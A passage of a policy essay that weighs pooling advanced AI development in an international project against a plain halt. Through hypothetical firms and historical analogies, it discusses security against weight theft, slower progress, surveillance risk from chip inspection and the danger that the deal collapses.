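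The inspectors who decide whether the project may restart should not answer to its owners, who all want it to restart. The project could sell its models to every country on equal terms, as Intelsat did with satellite capacity, and companies could go on competing below the trigger. But votes and contracts give limited protection against the country where the data centers stand. Britain joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 under an agreement that promised collaboration. After the war, Congress barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which then had to build its own bomb. Cedar's government would worry about being cut off in the same way if the project were in America, as would Alder's if it were in China.

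The essay on AI 2040 warns that governments with physical access to the computers running AI could read much of what people do with it. Any treaty that relies on close inspection of chips carries some of that risk, whether it pools development or simply halts it.

### Theft and slower progress

Pooling would put everyone's best methods in one place, where a spy from any member could reach them all. During the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Members of an AI pool would already be entitled to much of the shared work, so the worst theft would be of the model weights, because a member that stole them could run the model at once and leave the pool.

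Alder would still have to guard its model under a halt without pooling, so this danger would remain. One project with government support would have a better chance of meeting RAND's highest security standard than five companies working separately. But pooling would give Alder's methods to Birch and Cedar, which a plain halt avoids. AI 2040 avoids the problem by having everyone publish. The AI Futures Project considers publishing more attractive within an international deal than for the United States alone.

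A single project would probably also improve its models more slowly than competing companies would. Unitization raises an oil field's output because the oil is already there, whereas AI developers have to discover their improvements, and competition pushes them to look. Above the trigger, however, slower progress is partly intended. The pool might even restart sooner than Alder would alone, because Birch's safety researchers would be working on the same problem. An indefinite halt is worse for customers than a pool, since it provides no improved models.

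Customers would still have plenty of existing AI to put to use. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. They also think international agreements could allow years or even decades for safety work, far more than the United States could gain by slowing down alone.

The bigger risk is that the pool breaks up. AI 2040 estimates a 48 percent chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that countries that went back to racing might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so the race would be faster than the one they had stopped. AI 2040 would therefore have them destroy the data centers built since the deal.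 Any long halt has this problem, whether or not the developers pool their work.

Alder would be worse off if a pool broke up than if a plain halt ended. After a plain halt, the companies would restart with roughly the same gaps between them as before. After five years in a pool, Birch and Cedar would know everything Alder knew, and no court could reverse that. Alder should therefore ask for payment for its methods when it joins, in cash or in shares it can sell, and not rely on income from a project that might not last.
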